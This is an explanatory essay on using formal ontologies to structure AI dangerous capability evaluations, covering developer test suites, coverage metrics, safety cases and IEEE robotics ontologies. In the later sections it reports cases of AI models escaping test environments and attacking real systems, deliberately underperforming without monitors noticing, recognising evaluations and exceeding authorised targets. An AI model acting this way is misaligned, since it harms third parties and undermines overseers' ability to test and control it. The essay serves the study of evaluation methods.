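# Can formal ontologies of tasks, environments and hazards structure dangerous capability evaluations?

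## What an ontology is and what it could add to an evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm. A tester might connect a model to a practice computer network with known weaknesses and see whether it can break in and copy a protected file. A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both do worse on average than if they had chosen the 50% chance of $30. A propensity can therefore be too strong or too weak for a task, whereas more of a capability only helps.

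Developers use the results of dangerous capability evaluations to decide what protection a model needs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the procedure at Google DeepMind. Staff work out how someone could do severe harm with a model's help, then write a suite of tasks to represent the abilities that person would need. They set a threshold at which misuse becomes possible and find the score on the suite that corresponds to it. If the model scores below that, they can argue that it needs no mitigations. If it scores above, they restrict access, monitor use and tighten security around the model. Since nobody can run a real attack as a test, many of the tasks are proxy tasks, which are safe or cheap to run and give evidence about whether the model could do a dangerous one.

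Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy on a similar link between capability thresholds and safeguards. Frameworks of this kind have since influenced California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet part of the EU Act by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under the Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation and need not publish a summary of its risk report. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, which extends to recalling them, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

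So a good deal depends on tests that each developer largely designs for itself, with its own tasks, test environments and list of harms. Key terms can also be unclear. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company reworded it to mean the first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) and finds that two of the case's key terms, "stealth" and "basic situational awareness", lack adequate definitions. The paper recommends an ontological analysis, preferably with automated tools.

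An ontology is an explicit, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations between them and the rules they obey. A shared ontology could help evaluators see what a test suite leaves out and whether two results measure the same thing.

### An agent that has to free disk space

Suppose an AI agent has shell access to a server, so it can run commands as a human administrator would. The operator asks it to free 50 gigabytes of disk space. The server holds old logs, temporary files and one large folder with the only backups of a customer database that runs on another machine. Deleting that folder would be the quickest way to free the space.

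The task is the operator's request. The environment is the server, with its files, accounts and permissions. An affordance is something a particular environment lets a particular agent do, such as listing, compressing, moving or deleting files on this server. If the operator write-protected the backup folder, the agent would be as capable as before but would lose the affordance of deleting the backups.

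The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" in 1979 for the opportunities for behaviour that surroundings offer an animal. Researchers still dispute how to define it, according to the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science. The EU Code uses the word loosely. Its single list of "affordances and other systemic risk sources" includes access to tools, the number of users and the quality of security, without marking which items are affordances.

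The hazard is that the database ends up with no backup. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The IEC (2013), which publishes that vocabulary, reserves "risk" for the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe. The customer loses nothing until the database itself fails, which may never happen, but an evaluator can record the hazard without knowing how likely the database is to fail.

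The scene can test capability by checking whether the agent can find 50 gigabytes that are safe to delete. It can also test propensity by checking whether the agent deletes the backups because that is faster, or fails in the opposite way and is so careful that it refuses to delete an old log.

### From word list to ontology

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Aristotle's version had basic categories such as substance and quality. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2009) recounts that AI researchers borrowed the word and by the 1980s used it both for a theory of a modelled world and for a component of a computer system. People usually quote Gruber's definition from the 1990s, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice, such a specification consists of classes, their attributes, the relations among their members, and constraints on combining them.

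Critics object that this definition counts almost anything as an ontology, even a simple glossary. Gruber accepts this because he sees an ontology as an engineering tool defined by its use. *Ontologies Come of Age* (McGuinness, 2001) is stricter and places the candidates on a scale from bare catalogues to full logical theories. The table applies a shortened version of that scale to the server.

| Form | What it contains | On the server |
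|---|---|---|
| Word list | Agreed terms | log, backup, database, delete |
| Glossary | Terms with meanings in ordinary language | "Backup: a copy that someone keeps in order to restore lost data" |
| Taxonomy | Named categories, usually in a hierarchy | A nightly backup is a kind of backup; a backup is a kind of file |
| Ontology | Categories plus further relations and rules | Every backup is a backup *of* some data; deleting the last one exposes that data |

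A program can draw false conclusions from a hierarchy that people read without trouble. McGuinness's example is the early Yahoo directory, where "apparel" contained "women", which contained "accessories", which contained fragrances. A program that takes each step to mean "is a kind of" would infer that perfume is clothing and that it is made of some material. McGuinness therefore requires even a simple ontology to have a finite but extensible vocabulary, an unambiguous reading of its classes and relations, and a strict hierarchy in which every member of a subclass also belongs to the class above. A strict taxonomy meets these requirements, but for evaluations it is more useful to reserve "ontology" for the last row of the table, because developers already have plenty of category lists and the open question is what relations and rules would add.

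A rule for the server could run as follows. If action *a* deletes backup *b*, and *b* is a backup of data *d*, and no other backup of *d* exists, then *a* exposes *d* to permanent loss. In logical notation:

deletes(*a*, *b*) ∧ backupOf(*b*, *d*) ∧ ¬∃*c* [*c* ≠ *b* ∧ backupOf(*c*, *d*)] → exposes(*a*, *d*)

With this rule, a program can search the record of a test run for the hazard whatever command the agent used, provided someone has classed that command as a kind of deletion. A tester can also use the rule to design new tests, such as a pair of scenes that differ only in whether a second backup exists on another machine. The same deletion is harmless in the scene with the second backup. A taxonomy entry called "data loss" isn't enough for either use.

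Rules can also exclude scenarios that make no sense. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) use the example of a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. Their rules block any scenario in which a person is immune to measles but has had neither the vaccine nor the infection, so experts don't spend time on it.

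Good rules are hard to write. The one above misses an agent that wipes two backups with a single command, because when the program checks either copy, the other still exists. The program also needs a complete list of the copies, since a missing entry may mean either that there is no second backup or that nobody recorded it. McGuinness warned in 2001 that the more complicated ontologies may cost too much for some applications.

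### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated set of categories, or combinations of categories, for which a test suite contains at least one test:

coverage = (categories or combinations with at least one test) ÷ (all categories or combinations in the stated set)

Suppose a team lists five tasks, four environments and six hazards, which makes 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 combinations. If each test covers one combination, a suite of 30 tests covers at most 30 of them, or 25%, and fewer if two tests cover the same one. But the same 30 tests can easily include every task, every environment and every hazard, so the team could also report 100% coverage of its single categories. If the team chooses the tests carefully, they can also include every pair of items from different lists. Pair coverage is a familiar measure in automated vehicle testing.

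The percentage depends just as much on how the categories are drawn. Merging the six hazards into three leaves 60 combinations, of which 30 tests may reach half. Splitting each of the six in two gives 240, and the same 30 tests reach only 12.5%. Rules also change the percentage: if they exclude 40 of the original 120 combinations as impossible, 30 tests can reach 37.5% of the remaining 80. That gain is fair if the exclusions are right, but a team could also raise its percentage by excluding too much, so the exclusions have to be open to inspection.

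Hollek and colleagues deal with part of this by making evaluators declare the scope first. Experts write down the range of behaviour under test, which the method terms the operational envelope, and break it into criteria that a judge can answer with yes, no or "cannot be determined". Each criterion *a* gets a weight *w*(*a*) according to how bad a failure would be. Coverage is then

*C* = (sum of *w*(*a*) over the criteria with a recorded verdict) ÷ (sum of *w*(*a*) over all applicable criteria)

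For the measles chatbot, asking about a patient's vaccination status matters more than declining questions about other diseases. If those were the only two criteria, with weights of 3 and 1, a suite that tested only the first would have 75% coverage, against 50% without weights. Hollek and colleagues always report the pass rate and coverage separately, because a system can pass every test it was given while most of the envelope goes untested. They also hold that two coverage figures are comparable only if they share an envelope. The formula counts "cannot be determined" as a verdict, so a suite could in principle reach 100% coverage even if every test was inconclusive. The measles evaluation is hypothetical, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show that using it improved anyone's testing.

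No version of the formula accounts for hazards that nobody thought of, because they are missing from the denominator. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The EU Code also describes its lists as non-exhaustive. They contain 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. Taking one item from each list would give 1,820 combinations, which the Code does not require anyone to test. Some items also overlap, such as deception, which appears as both a capability and a propensity.

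### Comparability and agreement

Comparability is the degree to which the results of two evaluations measure the same thing. Suppose two laboratories both report that "the agent deleted the backups in 10% of runs". In one laboratory's test, a note in the folder warned that these were the only copies. In the other's, the agent had no way to know this. The first result is evidence of recklessness, but the second may show only that the agent lacked information.

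*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the background conditions that a report should give, including the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, and the limit on its computation. A report should also describe elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much, but low scores from such tests are hard to compare with low scores from more thorough ones.

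Carro and colleagues deliberately impose no new taxonomy. They want evaluators to keep their existing terms and describe their tests under common headings, which newcomers and policymakers can follow. This is a serious alternative to an ontology and takes much less work. Its weakness is that the same word under the same heading can have different meanings in two reports, as readers of Anthropic's threshold found.

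A formal definition doesn't cure that by itself, since someone still has to decide which category a test or an outcome belongs to. Is moving the backups to a disk that the system erases every night a deletion? Inter-rater agreement measures how often people who classify the same items independently choose the same category. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who put nearly everything in one category will agree often without thinking alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

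κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read 100 records of agent runs, mark each as hazardous or harmless, and agree on 80. If each marks about 72 as harmless, they would agree on roughly 60 by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The EU Code mentions reporting this kind of agreement as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. Raters who agree can still be wrong, though, because a bad definition can lead them to make the same mistake every time.

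### What to ask of fields that have tried it

Ontologies or taxonomies built for similar purposes already exist in robotics, driving, medicine, safety engineering and computer security, and AI evaluators have begun to build them too. Five questions help judge each attempt.

1. What did people formalise? A list of hazards is a much smaller undertaking than rules that connect hazards to tasks and environments.
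2. Who adopted it? A standard that only its authors use can't make anyone else's results comparable.
3. Did different people apply it alike? Kappa, or at least raw agreement, is the evidence to look for.
4. What happened when the world changed? Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and the latest revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Tests that someone had sorted under the old wording may need sorting again.
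5. Did testing improve? Higher coverage of a list is weak evidence, because the people who wrote the list may also have written the tests. It counts for more if testers found a failure they would otherwise have missed, or if two groups could compare results that they couldn't compare before.

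## How developers assemble dangerous capability suites today

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and what they concluded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all assess whether a model could do much of the work of AI research, because that might produce new models faster than anyone can test them. They share no suite for this, and their thresholds measure different things.

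### Five tests of AI research

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five evaluations of what the company calls AI self-improvement.

| Evaluation | Task | Environment and limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours to days | Code and records from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | A development kit with tests of speed and correctness | Speed against a baseline, if the code is correct |
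| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster | One H100 GPU, a chip for AI work | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model's result on a given benchmark | One H100, internet access, five hours | Share of the gap to a better-trained reference model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems | Computing power, data, up to three trial submissions | Rank among a reference set of solutions |

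Several of these scores are fractions, but a score of 0.5 means something different in each. In NanoGPT the score is (*t*₀ − *t*) ÷ *t*₀, where *t*₀ is the baseline training time and *t* is the agent's, so 0.5 means the agent halved the time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it needs a little over a quarter of the baseline time. In PostTrainBench Lite, 0.5 means the agent took the model halfway to the reference model's result. Averaging the two into a measure of research ability requires deciding how much a faster training run is worth in benchmark points.

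Two of the five can't have an exact counterpart at another company, because one uses bugs from OpenAI's experiments and the other, KernelGen 1P, targets OpenAI's hardware. A rival could build a debugging test from its own bugs, but nobody would know whether the two sets of bugs were equally hard. OpenAI has also changed its own suite. In December 2025 it tested GPT-5.2 for self-improvement with OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Only MLE-Bench remains, in revised form. OpenAI says that some of OPQA's problems were unsolvable under test conditions, and that models were nearing the maximum score on another older test.

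The thresholds are even harder to compare. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and has an indicative score for High on the debugging test. GPT-6 Astra fell short of that score with 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model at the High level for self-improvement that OpenAI released outside the company, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic's threshold, as reworded in April, concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which can't be read directly from the number of bugs a model solves. Google DeepMind used alert thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. If a model stays under one, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will also stay below the corresponding danger level, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety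 Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

In a recent change, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that the company used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This moves towards a more formal description because it records a relation between a test and a decision, which a plain list of tests leaves out.

### Two benchmarks that companies share

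The suites do overlap in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI reports results on both for GPT-6 Astra. Both benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
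| Starting material | The repair that fixed the flaw, but no example that triggers it | A description of the flaw and an example that triggers it |
| Partial progress | Credit for each of 16 stages, pooled over five attempts | No credit |
| Use of a different flaw | May count | Doesn't count |

A model that completes 12 of the 16 stages on every flaw but never runs its own code on the target would score 75% under ExploitBench's rules and 0% under ExploitGym's. The difference in the last row can also affect scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but says the figure may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another it recalled from training. ExploitGym's judge rejects such solutions.

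With a shared vocabulary for the stages of an attack, the record of every run could list the stages reached and the flaw used, and a program could then score the same run under either rule. The two percentages would still not be equivalent, because the targets and starting materials differ, but a reader could see how much of the gap came from the scoring.

The same benchmark can change between reports. OpenAI adjusted its ExploitBench scoring after the previous system card, raising scores slightly. It also switched to a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run. For its benchmarks that measure whether responses are safe, the company warns that new scores generally aren't comparable with those in older cards.

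It can also be unclear which model a test measured. When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that the filters flagged, and one app noted the switch only in a separate log, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An evaluator who missed the log could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. The record has to link each answer to the model that produced it, because an evaluator asked only for the model's name and version would have entered "Fable 5" in good faith.

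### From a threat to a proxy task

OpenAI, like Google DeepMind, starts its work on biological risks from the harm, first describing who might cause it and with what. Its High level concerns a novice who pursues a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert who pursues a new one. Specialists then identify the bottlenecks, the steps where such a person would most likely get stuck. For the Critical level, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, which helped it define five bottlenecks, including creative ideation and laboratory automation, and choose evaluations to monitor them.

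The next step is to find proxy tasks for these bottlenecks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI labels exploratory. One asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis and uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another asks for new methods in computational biology and grades accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous research that nobody can list in advance, and that inventive solutions to harmless problems are a useful sign of that creativity.

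That inference can fail if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, if the harmless problem does not require the same skill as the dangerous one, or if poor elicitation hides the skill. An ontology could explicitly record the links from harm to bottleneck and from bottleneck to task so that critics could challenge a specific link, but biologists would still have to judge whether it holds.

It would also show how much of the threat model the company has worked through. OpenAI gives five examples of who might cause biological harm: lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. For the High level, it developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and actor. If each scenario has one kind of actor, the three scenarios cover at most three of the five. OpenAI calls the scenarios representative and doesn't claim they are complete, but it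 keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't tell which actors are missing.

Finally, developers use benchmarks that already exist. MLE-Bench draws on public competitions that others set up for other purposes. PostTrainBench Lite covers 12 combinations of model and benchmark from a larger public suite and cuts the time limit from ten hours to five. These choices save work, but someone who started from the threat model alone might have chosen different tasks.

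### Speed, secrecy and expert judgement

The most obvious reason developers work this way is lack of time. A team with three weeks to test a model can't first negotiate a common vocabulary with its competitors. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) recounts that new versions of the model arrived on 6 November, the final report went to OpenAI on 13 November and the public release followed on 17 November. Before the release, the testers found that an early version, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

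Some secrecy is also hard to avoid. A detailed scenario for a biological attack could help an attacker, and details of an unpatched software flaw certainly could. Keeping tests private also keeps their answers out of training data, which is why OpenAI built one reverse-engineering test from 19 privately developed programs. But outsiders can't check the quality of a secret test. A public ontology might reduce this problem, since a developer could publish a task's category without the task itself, although in biology even detailed categories might reveal too much.

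Expert judgement can catch problems that a fixed score would miss. In one assessment, OpenAI's specialists asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They supervised for safety but gave no technical help. After 29 hours the model produced a working attack. The specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. An automatic grader might well have recorded a success at hour 29 and stopped. But if the specialists had first checked the browser against a list of the protections a realistic target must have, they could have saved the first 29 hours.

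### A safety case with undefined terms

The costs of loose terms are clearest when a developer turns test results into an argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. Write *H* for severe harm through scheming, *S* for stealth at the level of the best humans and *A* for basic situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it. The argument then runs:

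1. *H* → (*S* ∧ *A*): severe harm requires both abilities.
2. ¬*S* ∨ ¬*A*: the model lacks at least one of them, as shown by proxy tasks.
3. Therefore ¬*H*.

The argument is valid only if *S* and *A* mean the same thing in both premises. Suppose a model could do harm with only a rough idea of how people monitor it, but the proxy tasks require detailed knowledge. The model could then fail the tasks and still be dangerous. Ruling this out requires definitions precise enough to compare the ability in the first premise with the one the tasks measure.

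Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case with a team of six, each working about a day a week for three months. They found that it never defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the "model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind also hadn't published an analysis of hazards. The reviewers still praise the case as unusually explicit, and they could find these gaps only because the company had published its argument.

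The reviewers also cited two accidents against the first premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. However, Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash is the better counterexample because its estimated losses were at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

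In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tried to reuse the case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp considers harm unacceptable if it involves a single death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The reviewers' figure was $1 billion, a hundred times higher, so an argument that the model can't cause a disaster of that size is of little use to RobotCorp. The case also relied on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get when they buy access to the model.

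The paper lists 18 possible objections to RobotCorp's case, 11 of them to the part it took from Google DeepMind. One is that the vague term "basic situational awareness" leaves room to design or interpret tasks "towards a desired conclusion". The paper rates this objection as moderate, because a better definition can fix it. It rates three others in that part as high:

- A model might recognise a test and change its behaviour.
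- The claims about stealth and awareness both rest on the same kind of proxy task, so one flaw could undermine both.
- Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed model a stealth that it lacked when tested.

A formal description of the tested and deployed systems would expose the last of these immediately but do little about the first, which has become more pressing. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing.

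The proxy tasks gave only weak confirmation that the model lacked the two abilities. Barrett and colleagues assessed this by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without expert stealth fails the tasks 95% of the time. A model with it might still fail 60% of the time, because testers prompted it poorly or because it held back. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. A prior probability of 50% would rise to about 61%. A clearer definition of stealth might help people write more informative tasks, but it wouldn't strengthen the existing results.

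### Tests that reached the real internet

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

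An ontology could easily include the property that failed. For a test environment *e*:

isolated(*e*) ↔ ¬∃*h* [outside(*h*, *e*) ∧ canReach(*e*, *h*)]

An environment is isolated if no computer outside it can be reached from within. Anthropic's testers already believed that their environment was isolated. If someone had entered "isolated" in a formal description, a program would have reasoned correctly from a false statement and concluded, for instance, that an attack on any server in the test was harmless. To catch the mistake, someone had to try to connect to an outside computer from inside the environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeded.

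A formal description could still have prompted that check. It could record separately what the configuration is supposed to do, what the testers tell the model and what a measurement shows, and it could require a recent measurement confirming isolation before any cyber test starts. In the Anthropic incidents, the intended configuration agreed with what the testers told the model, but a measurement would have contradicted both. A one-page checklist could contain the same rule. The ontology would be more useful with hundreds of different environments, where a program could work out which tests need the check and block those that lack it.

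Even if an environment passes an initial isolation check, a developer has to check it again for each new model, because the same environment can contain one model and not another. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests whether models can break through the kinds of software that contain them, including programs that restrict outgoing traffic. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, including one of the three traffic filters, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one target and none of the filters. Isolation in this sense depends on affordances, meaning what a particular model can do in the environment. The targets resemble parts of OpenAI's internal systems, but the company has further layers of protection behind them.

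After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing and built a new propensity evaluation, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company later added to its system card that finding no failures in its alignment evaluations doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Suites often grow this way, with developers writing a test for a hazard after an accident reveals it. A list of hazards drawn up beforehand might have included "the agent attacks a real system because it believes the system is simulated", but only if someone had thought of combining a false belief with an open connection.

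The incidents also affected Anthropic's risk ratings. In July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supported its assessment partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had rated as a very low alignment risk. By September Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. An assessment that relies on another should be reviewed when the other changes. Software can find all such dependencies if someone has recorded them in a consistent form, but when they are recorded only in prose, people have to find them and may not remember the connection.

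### Reporting standards as a lighter remedy

Much of this calls for better reporting, not necessarily an ontology. Under STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers would disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on how to choose and run automated benchmarks for language models and report the results. Both let developers keep their own tasks and terms, as do the common headings that Carro and colleagues proposed.

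Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar for safety cases. They say reviewers should obtain a statement of the decision the case supports, a definition of the harm, models of the system and its surroundings, the period for which the case stays valid and the underlying hazard analysis. A form with these headings would have exposed most of the gaps they found in Google DeepMind's case, because the sections would have been blank. It would also have taken far less work than a formal ontology of AI risk.

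RobotCorp's fictional safety case identifies the coding agent by its model version, its permissions and its scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. If any of the three changes, the agent may not add code to the company's products until someone validates it again. A program can enforce this rule with a three-field record, without any general theory of agents or environments.

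Such forms are better at preventing omissions than wrong entries. Before the tests that went wrong, an evaluator at Anthropic could have entered "none" under "internet access" and left nothing blank. A stricter form would require the result and time of a connection test.

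## The IEEE ontology standards for robots

Roboticists have tried something much more elaborate than a better form. Since 2011, working groups at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, have been writing ontologies that cover robots, their surroundings and their tasks. Their problem resembles that of evaluators. A factory or care home may own robots from several makers, and someone has to work out which robots can do a given job in a given place.

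IEEE (2015) published the original standard, 1872-2015, as a formal vocabulary for people and robots to share. Its main ontology is CORA, the Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation. Three other ontologies support CORA. CORAX covers design, interaction and physical environments, RPARTS covers robot parts, and POS covers position and orientation. IEEE later extended this work to autonomous robots in 1872.2-2021 and to tasks in 1872.1-2024.

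### What CORA defines

CORA builds on the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO). An upper ontology is a very general one to which more specific ontologies attach. SUMO divides everything into physical things, which have a place in space and time, and abstract things, which don't. Physical things are either objects, such as a cup, or processes, such as filling the cup.

Fiorini, Carbonera and colleagues (2014), in *Extensions to the core ontology for robotics and automation*, place robots under two of SUMO's classes:

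robot(*x*) → device(*x*) ∧ agent(*x*)

In CORA, every robot is a device, meaning an artefact that serves as a tool in some process, and an agent, meaning something that can act on its own and change the world. But CORA gives no conditions that are enough to make something a robot. Fiorini and colleagues left them out because roboticists disagree about the word, and they accept that the definition covers machines that some roboticists would exclude. A program can therefore reject a description of a robot that isn't a device, but it can't work out that a new machine is a robot. A category of AI evaluations defined this way would have the same limit. Software could catch some misclassified tests, but people would still have to classify the tests, and they might classify the same test differently.

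CORA's treatment of autonomy is more useful to an evaluator. It defines autonomy as a relation between a robot and a particular process, with five modes: fully autonomous, semi-autonomous, teleoperated, remote-controlled and automated (following a script without adapting). A cleaning robot may be fully autonomous when it looks for dirt and semi-autonomous when it plans a route. A single autonomy label for the whole of OpenAI's browser assessment would hide a similar difference, because GPT-6 Astra built its attack without technical help but adapted it only when specialists asked.

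"Robot part" is also a relation that holds between a device and a robot while the two are connected. It was a class in an earlier version, so modellers had to create an extra class, such as "wheel as robot part", for every kind of device. The models became so complex that the group feared the scheme would discourage people from using it.

CORAX adds a definition of a physical environment. An environment has at least one region as a part, and it depends on some landmark, as an office depends on its walls. Any other physical object *x* that is part of environment *e* must lie in one of its regions:

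part(*x*, *e*) → ∃*r* [region(*r*) ∧ part(*r*, *e*) ∧ locatedIn(*x*, *r*)]

The group found it needed CORAX by comparing CORA with an existing ontology for kitting (gathering the parts for an assembly job). CORA and SUMO together lacked important concepts from the kitting ontology, and CORAX and POS supplied most of them. Evaluators could test a proposed ontology in the same way, by trying to describe a few published benchmarks in its terms.

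### Two languages and two upper ontologies

CORA exists in two versions. The version in the standard uses SUO-KIF, SUMO's own logical language, which can express very general rules. The other uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which has ready-made editors and reasoning software. The main form of OWL limits what can be expressed so that a program can always determine whether a statement follows from the ontology. With full first-order logic, a query might never return an answer, as Olivares-Alarcos, Beßler and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review and comparison of ontology-based approaches to robot autonomy*.

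The OWL version of CORA is therefore weaker. According to Bioregistry's *Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation*, an entry in a registry of ontologies, it contains the hierarchy of concepts and relations plus a few rules. Those rules cover which classes can't overlap, how relations behave and what kinds of things they connect. The CORAX rule about objects and regions is none of these. A program with only the OWL version would accept a kitchen with a cupboard that lies in none of the kitchen's regions. In general, every arrangement of things that the SUO-KIF version permits is also possible under the OWL version, but not the reverse:

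permitted(SUO-KIF) ⊂ permitted(OWL)

This matters for evaluations because rules are the reason to prefer an ontology to a taxonomy. If evaluators write careful rules in an expressive language and then distribute a simpler version for everyday software, most users will get something close to a taxonomy. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (2024) criticises CORA for this, finding that it reuses SUMO's hierarchy without SUMO's formulas and is fit only for simple classification queries.

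The other upper ontology roboticists often use is DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, which aims to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense. According to Gonçalves, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues in *IEEE Standard for Autonomous Robotics Ontology*, the group that wrote 1872.2 aligned its definitions with both SUMO and DOLCE because research teams were already using both.

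The choice of upper ontology constrains the ontologies built on it. SUMO restricts its class of intentional processes to cognitive agents, which it defines as biological organisms, so Balakirsky, Schlenoff and colleagues (2017) couldn't use the class for robot tasks in *Towards a Robot Task Ontology Standard*. An evaluator who wanted to record that an AI agent deleted a file on purpose would run into the same restriction.

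### Behaviour, function and task

The most useful distinction in 1872.2 is between a robot's function, which is what it is supposed to do, and its manifested behaviour, which is how its qualities and its relationships to the other things in an event change. In an example from Gonçalves and colleagues, a two-armed robot fixed to a table has to make coffee, and a mobile robot fetches the cup from a distant shelf. The mobile robot's function is to put the cup within reach, while its manifested behaviour includes the change in its location and the start and end of its contact with the cup. An engineer can systematically compare function and behaviour because they have separate entries.

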